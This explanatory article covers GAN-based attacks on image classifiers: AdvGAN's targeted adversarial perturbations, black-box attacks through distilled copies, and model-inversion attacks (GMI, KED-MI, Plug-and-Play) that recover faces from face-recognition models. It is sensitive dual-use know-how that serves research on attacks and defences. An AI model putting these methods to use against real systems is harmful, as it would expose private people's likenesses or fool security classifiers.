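# GAN-based white-box attacks on image classifiers: AdvGAN, GMI, KED-MI and the Plug-and-Play attack

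## Two ways to turn a GAN against an image classifier

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture a label from a fixed list. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of networks that learns from a collection of pictures to make new ones of the same kind. Someone who has a copy of another party's classifier can use a GAN to make it mislabel pictures or to find out what its training pictures looked like. In *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018) trained a GAN called AdvGAN to do the first. It alters pictures slightly, so that they still look right to a person but get a wrong label. The second is called model inversion. GMI, KED-MI and the Plug-and-Play attack do this by searching the pictures that a GAN can make for ones that reveal a person or thing in the training set.

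To illustrate both attacks, suppose a company trains a face-recognition classifier on 30,000 photographs of its 1,000 employees, roughly the scale of the face classifiers that Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019) attacked with GMI in *The Secret Revealer*. The classifier assigns each photograph one of 1,000 identity numbers. This is the target classifier, and the employees' photographs are its private data.

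### From pixels to a loss, and back again

A photograph reaches the classifier as a list of numbers. At 64 by 64 pixels with three colour values each, there are 12,288 of them. Each layer of the network multiplies the list it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple non-linear function. In the notation of Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Model Inversion Attacks and Defenses*, layer $l$ computes

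$$h^{(l)} = f\left(W^{(l)} h^{(l-1)} + b^{(l)}\right).$$

The last layer puts out one number per employee. These numbers are the logits, and they can have any size and either sign. The softmax function turns them into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{o_c}}{\sum_k e^{o_k}},$$

where $o_c$ is the logit for person $c$. With only three people and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the scores come to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

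During training, the owner measures the error with the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the score for the correct person. The loss is 0.41 if the photograph shows the first of the three people and 2.41 if it shows the third. Backpropagation then applies the chain rule of calculus backwards through the layers to compute the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. The owner moves all the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many photographs.

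Anyone who holds the network can instead leave the weights as they are and carry the chain rule one step further, down to the pixels. This shows which way to change each of the 12,288 input numbers to raise or lower any chosen employee's score. The backward pass starts with the derivative of the loss with respect to each logit. *Plug & Play Attacks* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2022) gives this derivative as the score minus the desired score, which is 1 for the chosen person and 0 for everybody else. In the small example, it is 0.67 − 1 = −0.33 for the first person, so raising that logit lowers the loss.

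### Who holds the weights

An attacker with white-box access has the classifier's architecture and weights, both of which are needed to follow the gradient to the input. An attacker with black-box access can only send in pictures and read the output, either the scores or just a label. *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* (Fang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes how black-box attackers estimate gradients from queries or search by trial and error. AdvGAN's setting lies between the two, and Xiao and colleagues named it semi-white-box. The attacker needs the classifier while training the generator but not afterwards, when the generator produces alterations for new pictures on its own.

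How often an attacker would have the weights is debatable. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, consider black-box access more realistic because an attacker rarely knows the inside of the victim's model, but they value white-box tests as a measure of the worst case. Researchers on inversion describe several ways an attacker could get the weights. Chen, Kahla and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks*, which introduced KED-MI, name TensorFlow Hub and ModelDepot, sites from which anyone could download entire models. Struppek and colleagues add hacks, leaks and a malicious cloud provider with direct access to the model. In their example, someone steals the face-recognition model used to unlock a phone, with no record of whose phone it came from, and tries to recover the owner's appearance from the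 model alone. Publication is the least speculative of these routes because it requires no crime, and a model's owner who believes that training data can't be recovered from a trained network has little reason to withhold the weights.

### Keeping the picture, changing the label

Given a photograph $x$ of employee 17, an adversarial example is a second picture $x'$ that looks like the same photograph to a person but that the classifier assigns to someone else. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier chooses any wrong employee. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a specific one, say employee 402, perhaps because 402 is allowed to open a door that 17 is not. Attackers usually keep $x'$ close to $x$ by letting no pixel value change by more than a bound $\epsilon$.

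Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that such a small change can suffice because its effects add up across many inputs. If a unit computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, with weights of average size $m$, moving every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by $\epsilon m n$. The shift grows with the number of inputs, even though no single input changes by more than $\epsilon$. For the 12,288 inputs of the example, a change of 0.01 in each and an average weight of 0.1 would move the sum by about 12. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the usual designs behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. Wiyatno and colleagues list several rival explanations and treat the question as open.

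The argument led to the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the gradient at the pixels once and moves every pixel value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x \ell(x, y)\right),$$

with $y$ the true label and $\ell$ the classifier's loss. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used it with $\epsilon = 0.25$ on a scale from 0 to 1, and their network got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong. The method carries no guarantee for any single picture, since a higher loss need not tip the label over.

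FGSM is also cheap enough to use as a source of training data. In adversarial training the owner computes such examples afresh as the network changes and trains on them along with the clean pictures, giving the two losses equal weight in the original experiments. This cut the error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left it at 86.2% in one version and 90.4% in another, so the direction of the change mattered and its size did not. (The word "adversarial" in this name has nothing to do with GANs, which also involve a kind of adversarial training, and the coincidence confuses many readers.)

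### Keeping the label, looking for the picture

In model inversion, the attacker has no photograph of employee 17 and wants to find out whose face belongs to the classifier's output 17. In its simplest form, the attack searches for the picture $x$ that maximizes $\log p_{17}(x)$. Inversion and adversarial attacks follow the same gradient through the same fixed weights, but inversion has no original image that the result must stay close to. An adversarial example causes a wrong decision, whereas inversion exposes a person who may never have had any contact with the attacker. In *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, Wang and Luan (2026) place inversion among the attacks that run from a model back to its data, together with membership inference, which tries to determine whether a given record was in the training set.

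The first inversion attack, in 2014, inferred patients' genetic markers from a linear model that predicted doses of the drug warfarin. A year later, some of the same researchers ran gradient descent directly on the pixels of grey-scale pictures and recovered blurred faces from shallow face-recognition networks. When Zhang and colleagues tried this pixel-by-pixel method on three deep face classifiers, it produced pictures with no recognisable features. The target classifiers assigned these pictures to the right people, but a second classifier, which Zhang's team had trained to check the results, identified essentially none of them.

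Zhang and colleagues likened these patterns to adversarial examples. The comparison is apt because the search had found inputs that the classifier labels as a person but that do not look like that person. Many different changes to an image can raise the score for employee 17, and most of them do not produce a face. An attacker therefore needs an image prior to keep the search to realistic pictures. In the attacks that follow, that prior is the generator of a GAN.

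Struppek and colleagues try to recover the features that distinguish a person, such as hair colour, wrinkles or the distance between the pupils. This aim is more modest than the word "reconstruction" suggests, because they do not expect to recover any particular training photograph and do not try to match the background or clothing.

### What the generator does in each attack

A GAN consists of a generator $G$, which makes pictures, and a discriminator $D$, which estimates the probability that a picture is real. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compared the two to counterfeiters and police, each improving under pressure from the other. The generator starts from a latent vector $z$, a list of random numbers, and turns it into a picture $G(z)$. Training is a contest over one quantity:

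$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\log D(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_z\left[\log\left(1 - D(G(z))\right)\right].$$

The first term is high when the discriminator gives real pictures a probability near 1, and the second is high when it gives generated pictures a probability near 0. Training alternates between the two networks, one or a few steps at a time, updating the discriminator to raise the total and the generator to lower the second term, which is the only one it affects. Early in training, the discriminator recognises the generator's crude output so easily that the second term yields hardly any gradient, so in practice the generator is trained to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead.

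If training reaches its theoretical optimum, the generated pictures follow the same distribution as the real ones, and the discriminator can do no better than output 1/2 for every picture. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity, so it doesn't guarantee this result for GANs trained in practice. One known failure is collapse, where the generator maps many different latent vectors to the same picture. This is a serious defect for an inversion attacker, because the search can only find faces that the generator can produce.

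In AdvGAN the generator's input is a photograph. For the picture $x$ of employee 17 it puts out a perturbation $G(x)$, a faint pattern of the same dimensions, and the attacker adds the two. The sum $x + G(x)$ then goes to the discriminator, which pushes the generator towards results that pass for unaltered photographs, and to the target classifier, whose loss pushes it towards the label 402. Once training is over, a single pass through the generator alters any new photograph. (The face example is only an illustration here. Xiao and colleagues ran their experiments on digits and on everyday objects, from MNIST and two other standard collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.)

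In the inversion attacks the generator has the ordinary job of turning latent vectors into faces, and the attacker trains it on public data, meaning pictures of other people. Then its weights stay fixed and the search begins. The attacker picks a latent vector $z$, makes the face $G(z)$, passes it to the target classifier and computes the identity loss, which in GMI is

$$L_{\text{id}}(z) = -\log p_{17}(G(z)).$$

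The gradient runs back through the classifier to the pixels, and from there through the generator to $z$. The attacker takes a small step in $z$, generates a new face and repeats, 1,500 times in the GMI experiments. The search changes only $z$, so it can only reach images the generator can produce. KED-MI changes how the attacker trains the generator, while the Plug-and-Play attack uses one that is already trained.

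### Scoring a reconstruction, and the faces used to do it

For adversarial examples, the score is the share of altered pictures that get the label the attacker wanted. Inversion is harder to score because the target classifier's own output can't be used to judge a reconstruction, as the pixel-by-pixel patterns showed. Researchers therefore train a separate evaluation classifier on the private data. Attack accuracy is the share of reconstructions that this classifier identifies as the attacked person. Papers often add a top-5 figure, which counts a success when the person is among the five highest scores. In the GMI experiments, the evaluation classifier correctly identified 96% of the people in real photographs. Chen and colleagues describe the evaluation classifier as a proxy for a human observer, but separate evidence is needed to show how good a proxy it is.

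Nearest-neighbour feature distance measures how close a reconstruction comes to an actual training photograph. A network turns both images into feature vectors, usually the values in its last layer before the logits, and the metric is the distance from the reconstruction to the closest training photograph of the attacked person. A lower distance is better for the attacker. The figures depend on the network and the formula, so they are comparable only within a single set-up. The GMI paper reports distances around 2,000, while Struppek and colleagues, who also used the face-recognition network FaceNet, report values near 1.

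The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares all the reconstructions with all the private photographs. A network trained on ImageNet's images of everyday objects computes a feature vector for each image, and FID measures the distance between the two sets' distributions of feature vectors. A low FID means that the reconstructions resemble the private photographs as a group, but it doesn't show whether the face reconstructed for employee 17 looks like employee 17.

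Three face datasets recur in these experiments. CelebA has 202,599 pictures of 10,177 people. FaceScrub has 106,863 pictures of 530 celebrities, about 200 each. Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ) has 70,000 high-quality pictures of people who vary widely in age and ethnicity, against varied backgrounds. Zhang and colleagues used 30,000 CelebA pictures of 1,000 people as private data and drew the public data from the remaining people, so that nobody appeared in both. The generator could therefore learn what faces look like in general without seeing a picture of anyone under attack.

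Splitting one dataset into public and private halves still gives the attacker an advantage, because both halves have the same style and framing. Using FFHQ to attack a classifier trained on FaceScrub or CelebA removes this advantage by introducing a mismatch between public and private images, called distribution shift. FFHQ images show the full head and its surroundings at high resolution, while FaceScrub and CelebA images show mainly the face at lower resolution. A generator trained on FFHQ therefore also produces hair, clothes and backgrounds that were not in the classifier's training data.

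## AdvGAN: training a network to produce adversarial perturbations

FGSM computes one gradient for each picture it alters. Stronger attacks need more computation per picture. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the FGSM step many times with a smaller step size, and after every step it clips any pixel value outside the allowed range to the nearest edge of that range. Optimisation-based attacks, such as the one that Carlini and Wagner published in 2017, search for the perturbation that minimises a weighted sum of its size and the classifier's loss for the label that the attacker wants. All these attacks start afresh with every new picture and compute gradients through the classifier each time.

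Xiao and colleagues moved the gradient computation into the generator's training, so the trained generator needs no gradients to alter a new image. In *Learning to Attack* (2018), Baluja and Fischer independently proposed training one network, which they called an Adversarial Transformation Network, to attack another. Xiao and colleagues credit Hu and Tan with an earlier GAN that produced adversarial examples of malware. AdvGAN introduced the discriminator to attacks on images.

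### One training step

Suppose the target classifier recognises handwritten digits and the attacker wants it to label every digit as an 8. A training step starts with a batch of 128 MNIST pictures. One of them, $x$, shows a 3 and consists of 784 grey values between 0 and 1, one for each of its 28 by 28 pixels. It enters the generator, whose design Xiao and colleagues took from image-to-image translation, a technique for turning one kind of picture into another, such as a sketch into a photograph. The generator outputs the perturbation $G(x)$, which is 784 numbers, some positive and some negative. Adding them to the original grey values gives the altered picture $x' = x + G(x)$.

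The altered picture $x'$ then goes to two networks. The discriminator compares it with unaltered pictures of the same true class, here other 3s, and estimates the probability that it is real. Because the real pictures all come from the true class, $x'$ must look like a 3 to pass, not just like any digit. The target classifier computes ten logits for $x'$, and the attacker uses them to calculate how far the classifier is from classifying the picture as an 8.

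Backpropagation carries both results back to the altered picture and from there into the generator. For the classifier's part of the loss, $\ell$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \left(\frac{\partial G_\theta(x)}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{x'} \ell ,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the generator's weights. The factor on the right, $\nabla_{x'} \ell$, is the same kind of pixel gradient that FGSM uses to alter a picture directly. In AdvGAN it is an intermediate result. The attacker uses it to change the generator's weights, so that the generator will produce a more effective perturbation the next time it receives a similar picture. The discriminator's weights change too, to separate altered from unaltered pictures better. The target classifier's weights stay as they are throughout.

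### What each part of the loss prevents

The full objective has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}} .$$

Training adjusts the generator to lower $\mathcal{L}$ and the discriminator to raise it. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the relative weights of the terms in $\mathcal{L}$.

The attack loss measures the classifier's distance from the target label $t$, averaged over the training pictures:

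$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\ell(x + G(x),\, t)\right].$$

The GAN loss has the same form as in an ordinary GAN, with the altered picture in place of one made from a latent vector:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\log D(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_x\left[\log\left(1 - D(x + G(x))\right)\right].$$

For training, Xiao and colleagues replaced the logarithms with squared differences between the discriminator's output and its target value, because earlier work had found this more stable.

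The hinge loss limits the size of the perturbation:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max\left(0,\, \|G(x)\|_2 - c\right)\right].$$

Here $\|G(x)\|_2$ is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and $c$ is a limit that the attacker chooses. With $c = 3$, the term is 0.5 for a perturbation with a norm of 3.5 and zero for one with a norm of 2.9. Xiao and colleagues say the term can also stabilise the GAN's training.

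Without the attack loss, the generator could satisfy the other two loss terms perfectly by producing a perturbation of all zeros. Such a perturbation has a norm of zero and leaves the picture unaltered, so no discriminator could distinguish the result from a real picture. In an ordinary GAN, feedback from the discriminator trains the generator to make pictures, whereas in AdvGAN it only limits the changes that the attack loss encourages.

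The GAN loss and the hinge loss limit the perturbation in different ways. A perturbation can have a small norm and still be conspicuous, for example if it puts a few bright specks on a black background. The hinge loss doesn't penalise such specks as long as the norm stays under $c$, but a discriminator can learn to detect them. The generator might also replace one 3 with a quite different but convincing 3. The discriminator would have difficulty detecting this, but the hinge loss would penalise the size of the change. The balance between the three parts of the loss depends on $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $c$, whose values the paper doesn't report.

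### A loss that stops once the label has changed

The attack loss could be the classifier's ordinary cross-entropy loss, computed for the target label. Xiao and colleagues used a margin loss from Carlini and Wagner instead:

$$\ell(x', t) = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} o_i(x') - o_t(x'),\; 0\right),$$

where $o_i(x')$ is the logit for class $i$. The loss is the lead of the strongest rival over the target. If the classifier gives the target label 8 a logit of 2 and its best rival, 3, a logit of 5, the loss is 3. Raising the target's logit by 1 lowers the loss by 1, and so does lowering the rival's. The other eight logits have no effect unless one of them overtakes the 3. Once the target leads, the difference is negative and the loss is 0.

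Cross-entropy, by contrast, keeps falling as the target's lead grows, even after the label has changed. With only these two classes, it would be 3.05 at the start, 0.31 when the target leads by 1 and 0.05 when it leads by 3. With the margin loss, a picture that has already crossed over contributes no gradient to the attack term, and only the GAN loss and the hinge loss still act on it. These favour a fainter perturbation, so training tends to leave altered pictures only slightly past the boundary between two labels. That is enough to fool the classifier used in training, but it leaves little margin if the picture is later given to a different classifier.

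An attacker can aim for a wider margin between the winning label and the others by lowering the floor of the Carlini-Wagner loss. *Towards Efficiently Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in IoT Systems* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) uses a floor of $-\kappa$ instead of 0. With $\kappa = 2$, the loss would keep falling until the winning label led by 2. Xiao and colleagues write the floor as $+\kappa$, which for any positive $\kappa$ would end the attack before the label changed, but they set $\kappa$ to 0, where the two versions are the same.

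### One training run in place of many searches

An optimisation-based attack solves for the 784 pixel changes separately for each image of a handwritten digit. AdvGAN instead optimises the weights of a generator, which are shared across all images. A weight change that helps with one handwritten 3 tends to help with others, because the classifier relies on similar strokes in all of them. After training on enough images, the generator has learned a general mapping from a digit's appearance to a perturbation that fools the classifier, and it can perturb a new digit in one forward pass.

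Such a rule is not guaranteed to exist, but its existence is plausible because some perturbations hardly depend on the picture. Wiyatno and colleagues describe universal attacks, in which a single fixed pattern confuses a classifier on all or most inputs. A generator that can adapt its pattern to each picture should do at least as well.

The reported time saving is large. For 1,000 adversarial examples, Xiao and colleagues report less than 0.01 seconds for AdvGAN, 0.06 seconds for FGSM and more than 3 hours (about 11 seconds per picture) for the optimisation-based attack. *AI-GAN* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) repeats these figures and adds 0.7 seconds for PGD.

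These times exclude the training of the generator. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that training takes extra time but don't say how much. If it took an hour, AdvGAN would become faster overall than the optimisation-based attack after about 330 pictures, than PGD after about 5 million, and than FGSM after at least 60 million. For an ordinary number of pictures, speed alone would therefore justify training a generator only if the alternative were the optimisation-based attack.

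An attacker using AdvGAN must also train a separate generator for each target label, as Bai and colleagues point out. Covering all ten digits takes ten generators, and an attacker who wanted to pass as any of the 1,000 employees in the face example would need 1,000. Later designs, including Bai's own AI-GAN, avoid this by giving the generator the target label along with the image.

Xiao and colleagues suggest that a fast generator could speed up adversarial training, which needs many adversarial examples. But adversarial training keeps changing the classifier, while AdvGAN fits its generator to a fixed one. The classifier's owner would have to keep training the generator too, and the 0.01 seconds does not include the time this takes.

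Once trained, AdvGAN's generator can produce perturbations without the classifier. This is mostly a convenience for an attacker who has copied the weights, since they can keep using the copy. It matters more to an attacker who has only temporary access, such as an employee about to leave, or who wants to run the attack on a device too small to hold the classifier.

### Success on classifiers without defences

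Xiao and colleagues attacked three classifiers trained on MNIST, called A, B and C, and two trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes such as aeroplanes and frogs. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were a 32-layer ResNet and a Wide ResNet, which has more units in each layer. On unaltered test pictures, the MNIST classifiers were 99.0% to 99.2% accurate, and the CIFAR-10 classifiers were 92.4% and 95.0% accurate.

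Models A, B and C assigned the target label to 97.9%, 97.1% and 98.3% of the digits altered by AdvGAN. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 94.7% of pictures against the ResNet and 99.3% against the Wide ResNet, the more accurate of the two. None of the five classifiers had any defence, and success rates fall steeply against adversarially trained classifiers.

These are high rates for a targeted attack, but the paper compares success rates between attacks only on defended classifiers, so it has no matching figures for FGSM or the optimisation-based attack on the same undefended ones. The results show that a single forward pass is enough to fool an undefended classifier nearly every time, but not whether a separate search for each picture would have succeeded in the remaining few per cent of cases.

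Each pixel in these pictures changed by at most a fixed amount, called an L∞ bound. The bound was 0.3 on MNIST, where grey values run from 0 to 1, and 8 on CIFAR-10, where colour values run from 0 to 255. This is 30% of the full range on MNIST and about 3% on CIFAR-10. A 30% change is easy to see, but MNIST digits stay legible because they are nearly white on black.

The hinge loss, however, limits the perturbation's L2 norm, which can differ widely from its L∞ norm. Changing 100 pixels of a digit by 0.3 each gives an L2 norm of 3, and so does changing 9 pixels by 1 each, from black to white. The hinge loss is the same for both, but only the first perturbation stays within the L∞ bound of 0.3. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 also stays within that bound, but gives an L2 norm of 8.4. Guaranteeing that no pixel changes by more than 0.3 through the L2 norm alone would require limiting the norm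 of the whole perturbation to 0.3, which would allow only tiny changes to the image.

Something other than the hinge loss must therefore have kept the pictures within the bound. The simplest way is to clip each value of $G(x)$ to between −0.3 and 0.3, but Xiao and colleagues do not describe this step. The timing of the clipping matters because the generator can adapt to it during training, whereas clipping only afterwards cuts off part of a pattern that the attack relied on.

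### What the discriminator contributes

To test how much each part of the loss matters, Xiao and colleagues also trained the generator on MNIST with simpler objectives, again under a bound of 0.3. The simplest, which resembles Baluja and Fischer's objective, added the attack loss to the plain L2 norm of the perturbation. It succeeded on 86.2% of images. Replacing the norm with the hinge loss raised this to 91.1%. The full objective, which includes the discriminator, reached 98.3%, the figure reported for model C.

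The hinge loss can explain the increase from 86.2% to 91.1%. A plain norm penalizes even small perturbations, so the generator can always reduce the penalty by making the perturbation fainter, even if some attacks then fail. The hinge loss penalizes only perturbations whose norm exceeds $c$, so the generator can use perturbations up to that size.

The discriminator's effect is larger and harder to explain. It reduced failures from 8.9% to 1.7%, although its purpose is to make pictures look natural and it further restricts the generator. A restriction can't make better perturbations available, so it can only help training find them or help the generator do well on pictures it hasn't seen. The discriminator may discourage the bright specks that a limit on the L2 norm permits. If clipping removes most of each speck, a generator that relies on specks would lose much more of its effect than one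 that spreads its changes evenly. Xiao and colleagues did not test this or any other explanation, and they report one figure for each objective without indicating how much it would vary if training were repeated.

Xiao and colleagues also compared the versions only on attack success. They added the discriminator to make altered pictures more realistic, but they did not measure whether pictures from the versions without it looked worse.

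### Larger pictures and human judges

Xiao and colleagues tested the attack on larger pictures using Inception-v3, a widely used classifier of everyday objects. They took 100 pictures, each 299 by 299 pixels, from an ImageNet-compatible set prepared for a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks. They gave each picture a random wrong label as its target. The attack succeeded on all 100 without changing any pixel value by more than 0.01.

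The bound here is 30 times tighter than the one on MNIST, but the larger number of input values makes up for it. In Goodfellow and colleagues' argument, the effect of a perturbation depends on the bound multiplied by the number of input values. That product is 0.3 × 784, or about 235, for an MNIST digit, and 0.01 × 268,203, or about 2,682, for a colour picture of this size.

A generator that serves a single target label can't handle 100 pictures with different random targets, so the test would have needed a separate generator for nearly every picture, or a modified design. The paper does not specify which it used, or which pictures the generator trained on. If it trained on the same 100, the result would show that AdvGAN can find small perturbations for large pictures, but would not show whether it can do so for new ones.

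A human perception study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, used the same pictures. Workers saw an original and its altered version side by side for two seconds, then had unlimited time to choose the more realistic one. Fifty workers made 500 choices, about five for each pair, and no worker made more than 20. They chose the altered picture 49.4% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

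Xiao and colleagues report a margin of 1.96 percentage points. A standard calculation for 500 independent choices gives about 4.4 points at 95% confidence, so the result is compatible with a true rate from 45% to 54%. Even at 45%, people would barely be able to tell the pictures apart at a glance.

It is less clear that AdvGAN's method is responsible for this result. On a scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.01 is less than three of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital picture, and people might miss almost any pattern that faint in two seconds. The study did not compare AdvGAN with FGSM at the same bound, or with AdvGAN trained without its discriminator, so it did not separate the effect of the method from the effect of the bound. It also did not cover the MNIST pictures, where the bound was wide enough for the perturbation to be visible.

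### Attacking through a copy of the classifier

AdvGAN needs gradients through the classifier during training, which an attacker with black-box access can't compute. Xiao and colleagues therefore had the attacker build a substitute by distillation, which means training a new network to reproduce another network's outputs. The attacker sends pictures to the black-box classifier $b$, records its outputs, and trains a copy $f$ to minimise

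$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[H(f(x),\, b(x))\right],$$

where $H$ is the cross-entropy between the two outputs. The pictures come from outside the black-box classifier's training data. The attacker then trains AdvGAN against the copy as if it were the target classifier and uses the results on the original. This is static distillation, because the copy no longer changes once the attack begins.

Its weakness is that the copy has learned to agree with the original only on ordinary pictures. The generator looks for unusual ones, and it will readily find perturbations that exploit quirks of the copy which the original doesn't share. In dynamic distillation, the attacker alternates between two steps to correct this. With the copy fixed, the attacker updates the generator. Then the attacker sends the newly altered pictures to the black-box classifier and retrains the copy on its answers to both the altered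 and the unaltered pictures:

$$f_i = \arg\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[H(f(x), b(x))\right] + \mathbb{E}_x\left[H\big(f(x + G_i(x)),\, b(x + G_i(x))\big)\right].$$

If a perturbation fools only the copy, the copy is then trained to match the original's output on the perturbed image, so the generator has to produce a different perturbation in the next round.

The difference in success is large, especially on CIFAR-10:

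| Target classifier | With the weights | Copy, static | Copy, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 97.9% | 30.7% | 93.4% |
| MNIST, model B | 97.1% | 66.6% | 90.1% |
| MNIST, model C | 98.3% | 87.3% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 94.7% | 10.3% | 78.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 99.3% | 13.3% | 81.8% |

On MNIST, static distillation worked far better against model C than against A or B. Xiao and colleagues had given the copy the same architecture as C, so an attacker who has to guess the architecture should expect results more like those for A and B. With dynamic distillation, the choice of architecture mattered much less, and the success rate varied by only about four percentage points across the three models.

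The dynamic version still depends partly on transferability, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one model to fool others, although Xiao and colleagues present it as an attack that does not. The generator gets all its gradients from the copy, and its perturbations must still fool a different network. But the attacker no longer has to hope that they will, because querying that network shows where they fail, and the attacker can update the copy accordingly.

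Dynamic distillation must query the black-box classifier with newly generated images in every round, whereas static distillation can record the classifier's outputs once and reuse them. The paper does not report the total number of queries, so it does not show how well the attack would work if the classifier's owner charged for queries or limited their number.

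## How AdvGAN and its successors fare against defended and unseen classifiers

AdvGAN's high success rates came from attacks on undefended classifiers whose weights or outputs the attacker could use. In practice, a classifier's owner can defend it with adversarial training, and an attacker may have to fool a classifier they cannot query. AdvGAN's success rates against defended classifiers were only 5.6% to 29.5%, although it usually beat the attacks that Xiao and colleagues compared it with. They claim that it has a high success rate under state-of-the-art defences compared with other attacks.

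### Perturbations made for the undefended classifier

Xiao and colleagues trained three defended versions of each of their five classifiers. They trained the first on FGSM examples. The second used ensemble adversarial training, which adds FGSM examples computed on two other networks. The third used iterative adversarial training, which replaces FGSM with PGD.

The attacker in this test doesn't know that a defence exists. They train the generator against the original, undefended classifier, then use the altered pictures to attack a defended version with the same architecture. Xiao and colleagues call this a weaker threat model. The test measures how well a perturbation transfers from one set of weights to another. An attacker with white-box access to the defended classifier would train the generator against that classifier instead, and would probably do better.

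The first number in each cell below is AdvGAN's success rate in per cent, and the second is the higher of the success rates for FGSM and the optimisation-based attack.

| Classifier | FGSM training | Ensemble training | Iterative training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 8.0 / 4.6 | 6.3 / 4.2 | 5.6 / 4.4 |
| MNIST, model B | 7.2 / 6.0 | 5.8 / 3.2 | 6.6 / 9.0 |
| MNIST, model C | 18.7 / 3.0 | 13.5 / 2.2 | 12.6 / 1.9 |
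| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 16.0 / 13.1 | 14.3 / 10.3 | 29.5 / 22.8 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 14.3 / 7.6 | 13.9 / 8.4 | 20.8 / 14.9 |

AdvGAN led in 14 of the 15 cases. The exception is model B with iterative training, where FGSM succeeded on 9.0% of digits and AdvGAN on 6.6%. On average across all 15, AdvGAN succeeded on 12.9% of pictures, FGSM on 7.0% and the optimisation-based attack on 6.9%.

Xiao and colleagues suggest that AdvGAN leads because its images look more like real ones. The optimisation-based attack may have done badly for a simpler reason, which is that it keeps each perturbation as small as possible, and a defended classifier has its boundary between two labels in a different place. A larger margin might have helped this attack more than it would have helped AdvGAN. The comparison also leaves out PGD, the strongest simple gradient attack of the time.

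The highest rates in the table are for CIFAR-10 with iterative training, which is odd because iterative training is meant to be the strongest of the three defences. Part of the reason may be that adversarial training often makes a classifier less accurate on unaltered pictures. If any wrong label counts as a success, the mistakes the classifier would make on unaltered pictures raise every attack's score. Xiao and colleagues don't report how accurate the defended classifiers were on unaltered pictures, so the size of this effect is unknown.

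In a black-box version of the test, AdvGAN attacked model B through a distilled copy and succeeded on 10.3% to 12.2% of digits, against 2.4% to 3.5% for the other two attacks. This comparison favours AdvGAN, because its copy was trained on model B's outputs, while the other attacks used digits made for model A and never queried model B. Oddly, AdvGAN did better through the copy than with model B's own weights, where it succeeded on 5.8% to 7.2%. A generator can evidently fit one network so closely that its perturbations work less well on a retrained version of that network.

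### The MNIST challenge

MadryLab, the research group that developed iterative adversarial training, provided a fairer test of a defence by publishing a defended MNIST classifier and publicly challenging others to attack it. Xiao and colleagues report results of 88.93% with access to the weights and 92.76% without it.

These figures give the share of altered digits that the classifier still labelled correctly, so a lower number is better for the attacker. With access to the classifier's weights, AdvGAN left it about 89% accurate, compared with 91.69% for the optimisation-based attack, 93.66% for PGD and 95.23% for FGSM, so AdvGAN caused about 4.7 percentage points more errors than PGD. Without the weights, AdvGAN left the classifier about 93% accurate.

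AdvGAN's black-box result ranked first among the attacks submitted by the time Xiao's team wrote the paper in 2018. That ranking doesn't compare AdvGAN with attacks developed since.

### AdvGAN++: starting from the classifier's features

AdvGAN's generator must learn what the classifier responds to from the pixels alone. *AdvGAN++* (Mangla, Jandial and colleagues, 2019) instead gives the generator random noise and the picture's latent features, which are the values at the target classifier's last convolutional layer. The generator then produces a complete altered picture, whereas AdvGAN's produces a perturbation to add to the original. The idea came from earlier evidence that a classifier's latent features are more vulnerable to adversarial changes than its input.

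The loss has three parts much like AdvGAN's, but the attack term lowers the classifier's score for the correct label, so the attack is untargeted.

On undefended CIFAR-10 classifiers, AdvGAN++ raised the success rate from AdvGAN's 94.7% to 97.2% on the ResNet and from 99.3% to 99.92% on the Wide ResNet. On MNIST model C, Mangla and colleagues report 98.4% for AdvGAN++, almost the same as the 98.3% that Xiao's team reported for AdvGAN. Mangla and colleagues list AdvGAN's rate as 97.9%, but Xiao's team gave that figure for model A.

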